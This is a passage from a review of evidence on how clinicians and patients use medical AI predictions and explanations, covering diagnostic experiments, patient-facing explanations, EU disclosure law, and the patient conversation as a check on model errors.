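The doctors' apparent resistance to errors may also have been partly a general reluctance to put the model's answer first. Across all 12 photographs, their first diagnosis with the model's help was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. They must have left many correct predictions out of first place, although they often listed them second or third. Such a reluctance would protect patients from wrong predictions only by also losing many right ones.

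That attitude might still have been sensible towards this model. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time, but in their own tests its average accuracy across the four main diseases was only 48%. The doctors therefore saw the model perform much better than it would have in a clinic.

The researchers also tested 320 medical students to compare them with the doctors. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs where the model was right. Doctors were less often deferential than students, by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that was just statistically significant. But this measure does not show whether anyone followed the model, because someone who ignored every prediction could also count as deferential if they knew too little to diagnose the photographs the model got wrong. Students would probably count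 as deferential more often than doctors even if both groups relied on the model equally.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate without help. Deferential lay people had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but some of the gap follows from how deference was defined, because people who are bad at the task are more likely to answer wrongly both times the model is wrong.

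The kind of explanation made no clear difference to the doctors' accuracy, which rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written reasons. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", which is true of these averages. But the gain with written reasons was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. These results don't establish that adding written reasons made doctors less accurate, and they give no sign that it helped.

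One result favours written explanations. Among doctors who read them, the more accurate also tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model. If this holds up, it could be useful, because a doctor with well-founded doubts can ask a colleague. However, the correlation comes from only about 40 doctors and does not show that they doubted the particular diagnoses that were wrong.

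### Seeing the model's answer first

Half of the participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the prediction and could then revise their answer. The others saw the prediction from the start, and the researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider. Everyone made two decisions, so the comparison between the two orders was fair.

According to the preprint's abstract, showing the model's answer first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the model was wrong. The detailed results are much less definite, since final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The difference was 0.5 percentage points for lay people and 2.0 for doctors, and either could be due to chance. Among people who saw the model's answer first, accuracy hardly changed once the answer was hidden, so hiding it did not undo its influence.

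The case against showing the answer first rests mainly on the number of deferential participants. When the prediction came first, their share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among doctors who read written reasons. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the measure has the weakness already described. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that the effect "was visible" even among physicians, which overstates the evidence. The result justifies testing the order in which a hospital's software shows predictions, but is too weak to settle which order is safer.

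### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without a model. The others received GPT-4 output as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 produced both the diagnoses and the explanations.

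The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation contained errors. For the ranked list, the last three columns refer to the top diagnosis.

| Type of advice | Accuracy gain over no model, in points | Model's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
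| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer. Both differences were statistically significant, although the confidence interval for the second runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

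Their figures don't support that explanation. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as with the short answer. The advantage came from the right diagnoses, which they followed somewhat more often with the reasoning. They also don't seem to have judged the diagnoses by the quality of the reasoning. They followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it did not. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow its right answers more often would have improved their scores.

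Some of the improvement also came from better diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Each case is worth five percentage points, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. The extra correct answer could therefore account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, if radiologists would otherwise have missed that case.

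Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the short answer. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in all three formats, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They note that this second check excludes the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. The difference between step-by-step reasoning and the short answer was also not significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

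The experiment had no true prediction-only group. The short answers averaged 63 words and the step-by-step texts averaged 189. The published example of a short answer mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the signs that the cancer had spread. The experiment therefore compared short explanations with longer ones from a slightly more accurate model.

The published example of step-by-step reasoning also gives the diagnosis, a cancer that started in the eye and spread, before the reasons, so the reasons can't have produced it. One reason is headed "Pathological Confirmation" but contains only the statement that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. The case description includes no result from that tissue. Because the explanation is written out, a careful radiologist could notice this by comparing it with the case. But the diagnosis was right, so a radiologist who rejected it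 because of the faulty reason would have made a mistake.

Radiologists who saw ranked lists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where GPT-4 ranked a wrong one first. This is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too early, and a list might be expected to help. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else, but that can't explain why the radiologists overlooked a correct diagnosis in second place. The seven cases may have been harder, because GPT-4 did not make the same number of mistakes in each format.

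There were only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group and five in the short-answer group, too few to rule out that the step-by-step format moderately helps or hurts error-catching. The study is fairly good evidence that this format helps radiologists make use of an accurate model. The radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful.

### Newer models

Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, although Spitzer and colleagues ran theirs in late 2025, when much stronger models were available. Neither experiment can show how well clinicians work with current models, which make fewer mistakes and may write more convincing explanations for the wrong answers they still give.

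A more accurate model could change the balance. Suppose written reasons had the same effect on lay people's decisions, but the model was right 95% of the time instead of 83%. For every 1,000 predictions, the text would lead to about 46 more correct decisions when the model was right and three fewer when it was wrong. The text would do more harm than the prediction alone only if following a wrong prediction were more than 14 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A hospital could reasonably show such text to help people benefit from an accurate model, but not to protect them against its errors, because they would catch fewer errors than with the prediction alone.

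The effect may change over time, because people who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. Developers could also ask a language model to give the evidence both for and against a label, as in one of the two favourable studies of error-catching in the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

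## Explaining a prediction to the patient

Clinicians use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is right, but patients have to choose a treatment and live with the result. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist whose screen shows an 87% chance that a spot on a patient's lung is cancer, along with a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises that nothing on the screen answers the question. Even a perfect explanation of the model's calculation would not be enough for the patient to decide whether to have a biopsy.

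### What the patient needs to know

Ankolekar suggests that an explanation for patients should cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how certain the recommendation is and what that means in practice, the system's known weaknesses, and the alternatives. The weaknesses include poorer performance in particular groups and any relevant information missing from the model's input.

Patients also need the clinician's own opinion. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the model may pass on its conclusion instead of an independent judgement. A clinician who noted an opinion before seeing the prediction could at least tell the patient whether the prediction had changed it.

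More technical detail is unlikely to help patients. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, and that too much technical information can lead patients to leave the decision to the doctor. Ankolekar therefore proposes judging an explanation by whether patients can afterwards answer the questions it was meant to answer. A clinic could test this by asking a few patients what their options were and how likely the prediction was to be wrong.

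### A sample explanation

The York diabetes predictor labels a patient as at high or low risk of high blood pressure over a period such as the next six months. Suppose that a clinic has followed 1,000 of its patients and found the following (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Developed high blood pressure | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Low risk | 45 | 855 | 900 |

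The label was right for 895 of the 1,000 patients, so the clinic could truthfully call the predictor almost 90% accurate. A patient who heard that figure together with "you are at high risk" might easily conclude that they had a 90% chance of high blood pressure. The table puts it at 40 in 100. Counts make this mistake less likely because the speaker has to say which people the number refers to. A doctor could explain a high-risk label like this:

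> "A computer program has compared your records with those of other people with type 2 diabetes and put you in its high-risk group for high blood pressure. Out of every 100 people in that group, about 40 get high blood pressure within six months and about 60 don't. I don't know which you'll be. The program used your weight and some of your test results. It didn't have information about your family's health, or anything that has changed since those tests. Is there anything I should know? Your blood pressure is a little high today, so the program may be right, but I'm not sure enough to recommend tablets. You could measure your blood pressure at home for a week, and then we'd decide. You could start tablets now, but they can cause dizziness or a cough, and occasionally a dangerous swelling. Or you could try changing your diet and exercise first. I'd do the week of readings. What would you prefer?"

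This takes a little over a minute to read aloud, and the patient's answers take longer. Ryan and colleagues were right to worry about the length of consultations, although a good doctor would discuss most of this anyway. The question about missing facts also lets the patient correct the record.

Patients labeled low-risk also need an explanation, because some of them will still develop high blood pressure. In the invented clinic, about 5 of every 100 do, and they outnumber the patients whom the predictor correctly labels high-risk. But the doctor has no treatment to propose to a patient labeled low-risk, so may never discuss the prediction with them.

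### Turning a feature score into advice

The sample leaves out the feature scores. If BMI were at the top of the chart, a doctor might be tempted to add, "Lower your BMI and your risk will fall", especially if the tool is meant to change patients' behaviour. Imperial College Health Partners describes a London project that aimed to use type 2 diabetes risk predictions as a "catalyst for change", including in how patients look after themselves. In workshops, patients were keen to use such tools and to engage with their own data. Their interest is a good reason to offer them information, but it doesn't show that acting on a prediction would make them healthier.

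The earlier stroke example shows what is wrong with the advice. The model predicted a 34% risk for a patient, and BMI's SHAP score was 10 percentage points. The patient might expect that an average BMI would cut the risk by 10 points, to 24%. But averaging the model's predictions over other people's BMIs, while keeping the patient's blood pressure the same, gives 20%, a fall of 14 points. SHAP splits the combined effect of BMI and blood pressure between their scores, so BMI's score doesn't correctly describe even how the model's own prediction would change.

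Feature scores also don't show what causes a disease, as the asthma example showed, so a patient who acts on one could be harmed. For example, a model might use the number of blood-pressure checks in the past year. Doctors check patients more often when they are worried about them, so a high number raises the predicted risk. A patient who cancelled appointments to reduce the number would lower their predicted risk but get worse care.

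Losing weight may still be excellent advice, but the evidence for it comes from trials in which people lost weight, not from the program's prediction. The doctor can say that the program took the patient's weight into account, and then explain separately that losing weight often lowers blood pressure.

### Trials with patients and the public

*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a study that the two published with colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. The 2,345 participants looked at photographs and medical histories of other people's skin problems and imagined that the problems were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One used web searches and other familiar tools. Another saw three to seven possible conditions from a prototype AI system, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment.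 The third used the same screens, but with conditions from a panel of dermatologists, to imitate a perfect model.

In *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026), participants named a correct condition in 22.8% of cases with the AI system and 7.9% with ordinary tools. This is a large improvement, but the AI system also made people more willing to guess. They offered a name in 62.3% of cases, compared with 41.2% with ordinary tools. Subtracting the correct answers leaves wrong names in about 40% of cases with the AI system and 33% without it. Even with the dermatologists' list, participants named a correct condition only 36.2% of the time, so better predictions alone would not have solved the problem.

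The AI system did not significantly improve people's choice of what to do next, such as treating the problem at home or seeing a doctor urgently. With the dermatologists' list, 63.5% of choices were suitable, against 60% with ordinary tools. People who used the AI system chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have in 30% of cases, compared with 27% in the control group, a small difference but in the dangerous direction. A person can correctly identify an infection without knowing that it needs urgent treatment, and Sayres and Liu suggest that the information may have been too general because it described each condition without considering how severe the case was.

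The study tested the whole display, so we can't tell how much the pictures and descriptions added to the list of conditions. The participants also had no symptoms of their own. In a smaller study, 110 people in California used a similar app for their own skin problems and then saw a clinician. Their ability to name the condition rose by 260% but remained low. They relied heavily on comparing their skin with the textbook pictures, so the range of skin tones and severity in those pictures matters a lot. The clinicians found the app helpful 92% of the time, partly because they and the patient could look at it together. They judged its predictions generally consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time. The other 14% of cases matter most for safety, and Sayres and Liu do not report what those patients believed or did.

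Decision aids give patients information and also ask what they want. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested one with 129 patients at a Texas clinic who had advanced knee osteoarthritis and were considering a knee replacement. Everyone received educational material. The intervention group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how much surgical risk they would accept and how committed they were to recovery. A model then estimated each person's chances of benefit and complications, and the surgeon went through the resulting report with them.

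| Outcome | Decision aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process | 68.9% | 48.8% |
| Less than fully satisfied with the consultation | 14% | 33% |
| Improvement in knee function after 4 to 6 months, in points | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Length of consultation, in minutes | 27.1 | 24.9 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The other two could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out important effects. The 95% confidence interval for consultation length runs from about two minutes shorter to six and a half minutes longer, and an increase that large would matter in a busy clinic.

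This is good evidence that the whole package made patients feel more involved. It is much weaker evidence that the predictions did so, because simply asking patients what they wanted might have produced most of the improvement. Patients and surgeons also knew who had received the aid, which could have affected the ratings. The better knee function is harder to dismiss, and it remained after Jayakumar and colleagues adjusted for the higher rate of surgery. They suggest that more engaged patients became more active, but they did not test this. Their outcomes also did not include the accuracy of the model's estimates or what patients did when an estimate was wrong.

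A newer trial, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, enrolled patients at one US clinic in 2021 and 2022 and added measures of decisional conflict and regret. It again compared a full AI-enabled aid with education alone, so it can't isolate the effect of the predictions either. Isolating that effect would require a third group that received the education and preference questions but no predictions.

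The same two surgeons in Texas also saw patients from both groups, and may have carried habits from one group to the other. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a Danish trial of a decision aid for hip and knee osteoarthritis, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomising surgeons instead of patients.

None of these trials deliberately included wrong predictions and measured whether patients questioned them. The melanoma experiment did, and the wrong predictions misled lay people most when they came with written reasons.

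### Telling patients about the model

Whether patients should know that a model contributed to their care is a separate question from whether anyone must explain how it works. The main argument for telling them is based on consent. Patients are entitled to know the reasons for their treatment, which include the model's prediction if it led the doctor to prescribe instead of waiting. Models can also make mistakes that no doctor would, such as relying on a hospital's tag in an X-ray. Patients who don't know about the model can't ask about it or request an opinion from someone who hasn't seen its prediction.

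Opponents of a general duty to disclose can reply that doctors use many tools that they rarely mention to patients, such as software that sharpens scans, and that doctors remain responsible for their decisions whatever tools they use. Disclosure could also lead some patients to refuse good treatment because a computer was involved. A hospital might add a line to its consent form and then claim that patients had accepted the risk of the model's mistakes.

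A compromise is to require disclosure only when the model substantially influenced the decision. The comparison with other tools supports this more than it supports saying nothing, since a doctor who prescribes tablets because of a blood test will normally mention the test. But clinicians may not know how much a prediction influenced them. The rule could also fail patients with false low-risk labels. If a doctor was inclined to treat a patient but decided against it because of a low-risk label, the patient has as much reason to know as someone who receives tablets, yet there is no treatment to consent to. As a safety measure, telling every patient whose prediction the clinician has seen seems better. This takes one sentence, but it does little good unless the patient also hears how often the model is wrong.

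### What European law gives patients

European Union law gives patients some rights to information about automated decisions, but these cover much less of medicine than they first appear to.

| Right | What the patient can expect | Main limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection law (GDPR) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | The decision must be solely automated | 2018 |
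| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that the system is in use | Only uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation, such as a hospital, that used an AI system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when a decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

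This right covers only the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, though Ankolekar writes as though it covered high-risk medical AI in general. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), puts devices in class IIa and above in this category, but not those that a hospital makes for its own use. Article 86 does not cover a device that is high-risk only for this reason. So the right could apply to a model that ranks patients as they arrive in an emergency department, but probably not to a diabetes predictor like York's in an EU clinic.

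The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The amending law does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether a patient could enforce the Article 86 right before December 2027.

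If a hospital installs a triage model before that date, the high-risk rules will generally apply only after a significant change to the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* describes a separate duty to inform people when an Annex III device makes decisions about them. This duty is the closest the Act comes to settling the disclosure debate, but it does not cover most diagnostic software.

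The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already fully in force. Its Article 22 gives people safeguards against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. Yet the experiments with clinicians show that this oversight may add little protection.

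Where the right does apply, the EU's highest court has made it fairly demanding. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling of 27 February 2025 about an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

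The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness. The reasons that GPT-4V wrote for another model's labels in the melanoma experiment would probably not meet that requirement, however sensible they sounded.

The court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This works well for credit, because the customer wants a different decision and a higher recorded income may produce one. A patient wants to avoid the disease, so a hospital that told a patient a lower BMI would have produced a low-risk label would need to add that changing the label would not necessarily prevent the illness.

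## Using the conversation with the patient as an independent check

Explaining a prediction to a patient also gives the patient a chance to correct it. In their hazard analysis, Ryan Conmy and colleagues counted this conversation as a source of data independent of the model. How much protection this gives depends on what the patient knows and whether the doctor is still willing to change their mind.

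### What the patient can add

The York diabetes predictor uses the most recent data in the patient's record. Since then, the patient may have lost weight, developed chest pain or stopped taking a medicine. The record lists the medicines doctors prescribed, which may not be the ones the patient takes. Suppose the record shows a normal blood pressure and a prescription for a blood-pressure drug. If the patient stopped taking the drug a month ago because it caused dizziness, the reading is probably out of date, and the doctor can learn this only from the patient.

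If one of the model's inputs is wrong, such as a mistyped weight, the doctor can correct it and run the model again. If the patient mentions something the model doesn't use, such as a mother who had a stroke at 50, the doctor has to judge how much it matters or order a test, because running the model again would give the same result.

Clinics need to record patients' preferences separately from their factual objections, because preferences have no bearing on whether the prediction is right. A lorry driver may accept that they are at high risk and still refuse tablets that could make them dizzy. If the clinic records this refusal as an override, the model will look less accurate than it is. A clinic can also mistake a factual objection for a preference. A patient who says "it's always high when I come here" may sound reluctant to take tablets, but they are making a claim about their blood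 pressure that a week of home readings could test.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) recommends working out whether a disagreement concerns facts, values, the use of data, distrust of automation or the lack of an option without AI, since each needs a different response. It also warns against letting software infer what patients want. It cites a review of 67 studies, which found that many systems predicted patients' preferences but few helped patients to express them. A preference inferred from old records could not serve as an independent check on the model's prediction, because both come from the same records.

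### What independence is worth

A conversation is an independent check if it is as likely to catch the errors that the clinician would otherwise miss as the ones the clinician would catch anyway. The number of errors left is

wrong predictions × share the clinician accepts × share of those that the conversation misses.

In the earlier invented example, the model makes 150 wrong predictions, and clinicians who see only the prediction accept 60% of them, or 90. If talking to the patient catches 30% of these errors, 63 remain. If the doctor instead talks to the patient only after accepting the prediction, asks fewer questions and takes vague answers as confirmation, the conversation might catch only 10%, leaving 81. That is 18 more errors, although the patient knows the same facts in both cases.

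A study that tested the conversation separately could miss this difference. Both conversations in the table below catch 45 of the 150 wrong predictions, but the second mostly catches errors that the clinician would have caught anyway.

| Conversation | Caught among the 60 errors the clinician would catch | Caught among the 90 the clinician would accept | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 27 | 63 |
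| Overlapping | 36 | 9 | 81 |

The conversation can also lead a clinician to reject a correct prediction. Clinicians in the example accept 765 correct predictions. Catching 27 errors through conversations with patients increases the number of correct decisions only if clinicians wrongly reject fewer than 27 (3.5%) of those predictions as a result. If they catch nine errors, they must wrongly reject fewer than nine (1.2%). Clinicians should therefore give more weight to a specific fact, such as a wrong date of birth, than to a patient's general feeling that the computer must be mistaken.

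Adding more people does not make a check independent if they all use the same data. If the weight in the record is wrong, the model, its explanation and a doctor who reads the record will all be wrong. Weighing the patient in the clinic would reveal the error because it does not rely on the record.

### Errors that patients find in their records

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three US health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake at some time, not counting spelling. Of those, 42.3% considered the worst mistake somewhat or very serious, or about 9% of all readers.

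Among the 356 very serious mistakes that the researchers could classify, 28% concerned a diagnosis, 24% the patient's medical history and 14% medicines or allergies. In 23 cases, the notes described a different patient. One person reported a tenfold error in the dose of an infusion. Another had been told they would not go on the list for a heart and lung transplant because of their BMI, but the BMI figure was wrong.

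These figures show what patients believed to be errors, and nobody checked the notes. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, a smaller survey in which 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) reported errors, points out that some reported errors may be disagreements with the doctor. Only 22% of the people Bell and colleagues invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to take part. The chance of finding a mistake also rose with the number of notes people had read, from 10% for one note to 27% for four or more, so a single consultation would probably reveal fewer mistakes.

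Patients in mental healthcare report many more errors. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey of 6,157 people in four countries, 48% said they had found an error and 35% an omission. The share reporting errors ranged from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden. The survey doesn't show whether Swedish records are worse or Swedish patients read them more closely.

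A patient who finds an error can help only by reporting it, and many do not. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, which analyses the Swedish responses alongside those of other patients, reports that about 42% of people who found an error or omission did nothing. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review, cites a survey in which 64% of adolescents did not act on an error, and a study in which 56% of parents who found errors in their child's record reported them. Some of these errors were probably trivial, but a doctor who asks "is this right?" could still hear about errors that patients would not have raised themselves.

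### How much doctors learn from the history

The history is the patient's account of their symptoms, past illnesses and circumstances, given in answer to a doctor's questions. Medical teachers often claim that it is enough to diagnose 80% of patients. Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, traced the claim through six studies, beginning with one from 1947. In these studies, the diagnosis made after the history matched the final diagnosis in 56% to 88% of patients, with an average of 76%.

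*Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) is particularly relevant because the hospital doctors in the study began with a family doctor's opinion. They wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. For 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis after the history matched the one the clinic accepted two months later. The examination and the laboratory tests each changed the diagnosis in only about seven patients. In 13 cases, the hospital doctor decided after taking the history that the family doctor's diagnosis was wrong.

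This is good evidence that a conversation can overturn an earlier opinion, but the figures probably overstate how reliable conversation is. The same clinic made the early and final diagnoses, so a mistake that nobody discovered within two months counted as a success. The researchers also left out 40 patients whose family doctors had already diagnosed high blood pressure. That is the condition the York model predicts, and it usually causes no symptoms. A patient can correct the weight in their record or mention a relative's stroke, but they can't tell from how they feel whether their blood pressure will rise in the next six months.

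A patient's history is less likely to be enough for a diagnosis in an emergency. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, studied people admitted to an academic hospital. The history was the key to diagnosis by itself in only about 20% of cases and together with an examination in another 40%, according to a news report on the study in HealthExec's *AIM*. Some emergency patients can't speak, and neither can sedated patients on ventilators, though relatives may know which medicines they take. Patients can't judge whether a shadow on their X-ray is cancer, but they may remember that another hospital found the same shadow ten years ago.

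### How the conversation stops being independent

The clearest evidence that a patient's account may not be an independent check comes from a simulation in which patients unknowingly passed on a wrong diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) asked 156 medical students and 44 doctors to assess a mannequin with the symptoms of a heart attack, while an experienced doctor answered their questions as the patient through a speaker. Every patient reported calling the family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, but the researchers randomly varied what the family doctor had supposedly concluded. Some of the students were told that the family doctor had concluded it was a heart attack, but none of the 44 doctors were.

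| What the family doctor had concluded | Students who were right | Doctors who were right |
|---|---|---|
| A medical emergency, with no diagnosis | 92% | 95% |
| A heart attack (correct) | 94% | – |
| A blood clot in the lung (wrong) | 27% | 65% |

The patient gave the same answers in every version and would have described a typical heart attack to anyone who asked. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute but asked no more questions than those who heard no diagnosis. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who asked what the pain felt like or whether it spread were more likely to reach the right one. Students who knew that these were typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

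The wrong opinion came from a human doctor, so the results apply only indirectly to models. The researchers also ended the doctors' part early because the difference was already clear, and trials that stop for this reason tend to exaggerate effects. Still, the damage was very large among students and substantial among doctors. Of the 23 doctors given the wrong opinion, though, 21 either made the right diagnosis or ordered a heart tracing, a routine test that would probably have revealed the mistake.

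A doctor who already believes a prediction can also steer the patient's answers. "You've been more tired lately, haven't you?" suggests an answer, unlike "How have you been since your last visit?" Patients who defer to doctors are especially likely to agree with a leading question.

Even an honest and confident patient may only be repeating the record. Someone who read "heart failure" in their notes last year will say they have heart failure, and the doctor may take this as confirmation. Asking who made the diagnosis, and after which test, helps the doctor tell whether the patient is adding new evidence.

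The same problem arises when patients consult a chatbot. If a patient pastes their test results into one and it agrees with the hospital's model, both may have relied on the same faulty result. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) notes that language models may flag diagnostic errors that patients and clinicians would otherwise miss, but that their fluency can mislead. Asking the chatbot to think again is not a second check. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy, because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. They advise the doctor to find out what the patient typed, what the chatbot's full answer was, and what the patient found convincing or worrying. A patient's worry may point to a symptom nobody has asked about.

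Language and education affect who can correct the record. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, people who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake, after adjustment for other characteristics. People with no more than a high-school education were 43% less likely than college graduates to report one. Their notes probably didn't contain that many fewer mistakes. A hospital that relies on patients to catch errors may therefore give the least protection to people whom the model's training data also represent poorly. An interpreter and a direct question about each important input would help more than access to the notes alone.

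A shortage of time makes all these problems worse, since open questions take longer than leading ones. Software may help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without an AI assistant at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, and found fewer errors in history-taking with the assistant. But if the same system makes a prediction and suggests the questions, it may direct the doctor towards evidence for that prediction. A hospital could reduce this risk by using a fixed list of questions that does not depend on the prediction.

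### A procedure for the consultation

The following steps would preserve as much independence as an ordinary consultation allows:

1. **Take the history first.** The doctor asks open questions and notes a provisional opinion before looking at the prediction. If an alert has already arrived, the doctor can at least talk to the patient before opening the explanation.
2. **Ask what would make the prediction wrong.** A high-risk label might rest on a reading taken while the patient was ill. A low-risk label might miss a new symptom, a family history or a medicine that the patient has stopped taking. The doctor asks about these possibilities whichever label appears.
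3. **Confirm the inputs that mattered most.** The doctor reads out the values and their dates, and measures again where possible. The screen should mark any value that the software filled in because the real one was missing.
4. **Correct the data and run the model again.** For facts that the model can't use, the doctor relies on judgement or a further test.
5. **Ask what the patient wants.** This comes after the facts, so that nobody mistakes a preference for evidence about the prediction.
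6. **Record any disagreement.** The note gives the doctor's first opinion, the prediction, what the patient corrected, and whether the remaining disagreement is about facts or preferences. It also names who will follow it up and when.

Feature scores help the doctor choose which inputs to check in the third step, but they can miss the most dangerous errors. If someone types a BMI of 42 as 24, the false value may be so ordinary that its score is close to zero, and the model labels the patient low-risk. The doctor should therefore also confirm the inputs that matter most across all patients, which for the York model would always include BMI.

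Recording the reason for a disagreement in detail is useful, particularly if the system can respond to corrections. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested seven AI systems on successive decisions from 96 cardiology admissions. Corrections that included specific clinical information resolved 73.6% of the systems' first errors, while just rejecting the answer resolved 24.8%. The corrections did not come from patients, but the result suggests that "she stopped the tablets in May" would be more useful than "the patient disagrees".

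Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Di Palma and colleagues propose similar safeguards and say these also need testing. The first step has the best support, which comes from the simulated heart attacks, although the melanoma experiment found no clear difference in final accuracy between deciding before and after seeing a model's answer. This step also adds little work, because a doctor who takes a history anyway only has to take it earlier.

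### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have tested whether talking to the patient helps doctors catch a model's wrong predictions. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial, PRIMA-AI, which involved 76 kidney transplant patients in Berlin. For half of them, doctors could see a model's estimate of the risk that the transplanted kidney would fail within a year. The researchers hoped this would prompt conversations about what to do if the kidney failed.

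Over the next 12 months, 39% of these patients and 40% of the others recalled such a conversation. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the doctors made little use of the estimates. One doctor reported using the tool at every visit, and the rest reported using it at no more than 30% of visits. Their reasons included lack of time, no obvious need for the estimate and its placement in a separate tab. A hospital can't assume that installing a model will lead doctors to discuss its predictions, let alone question them.

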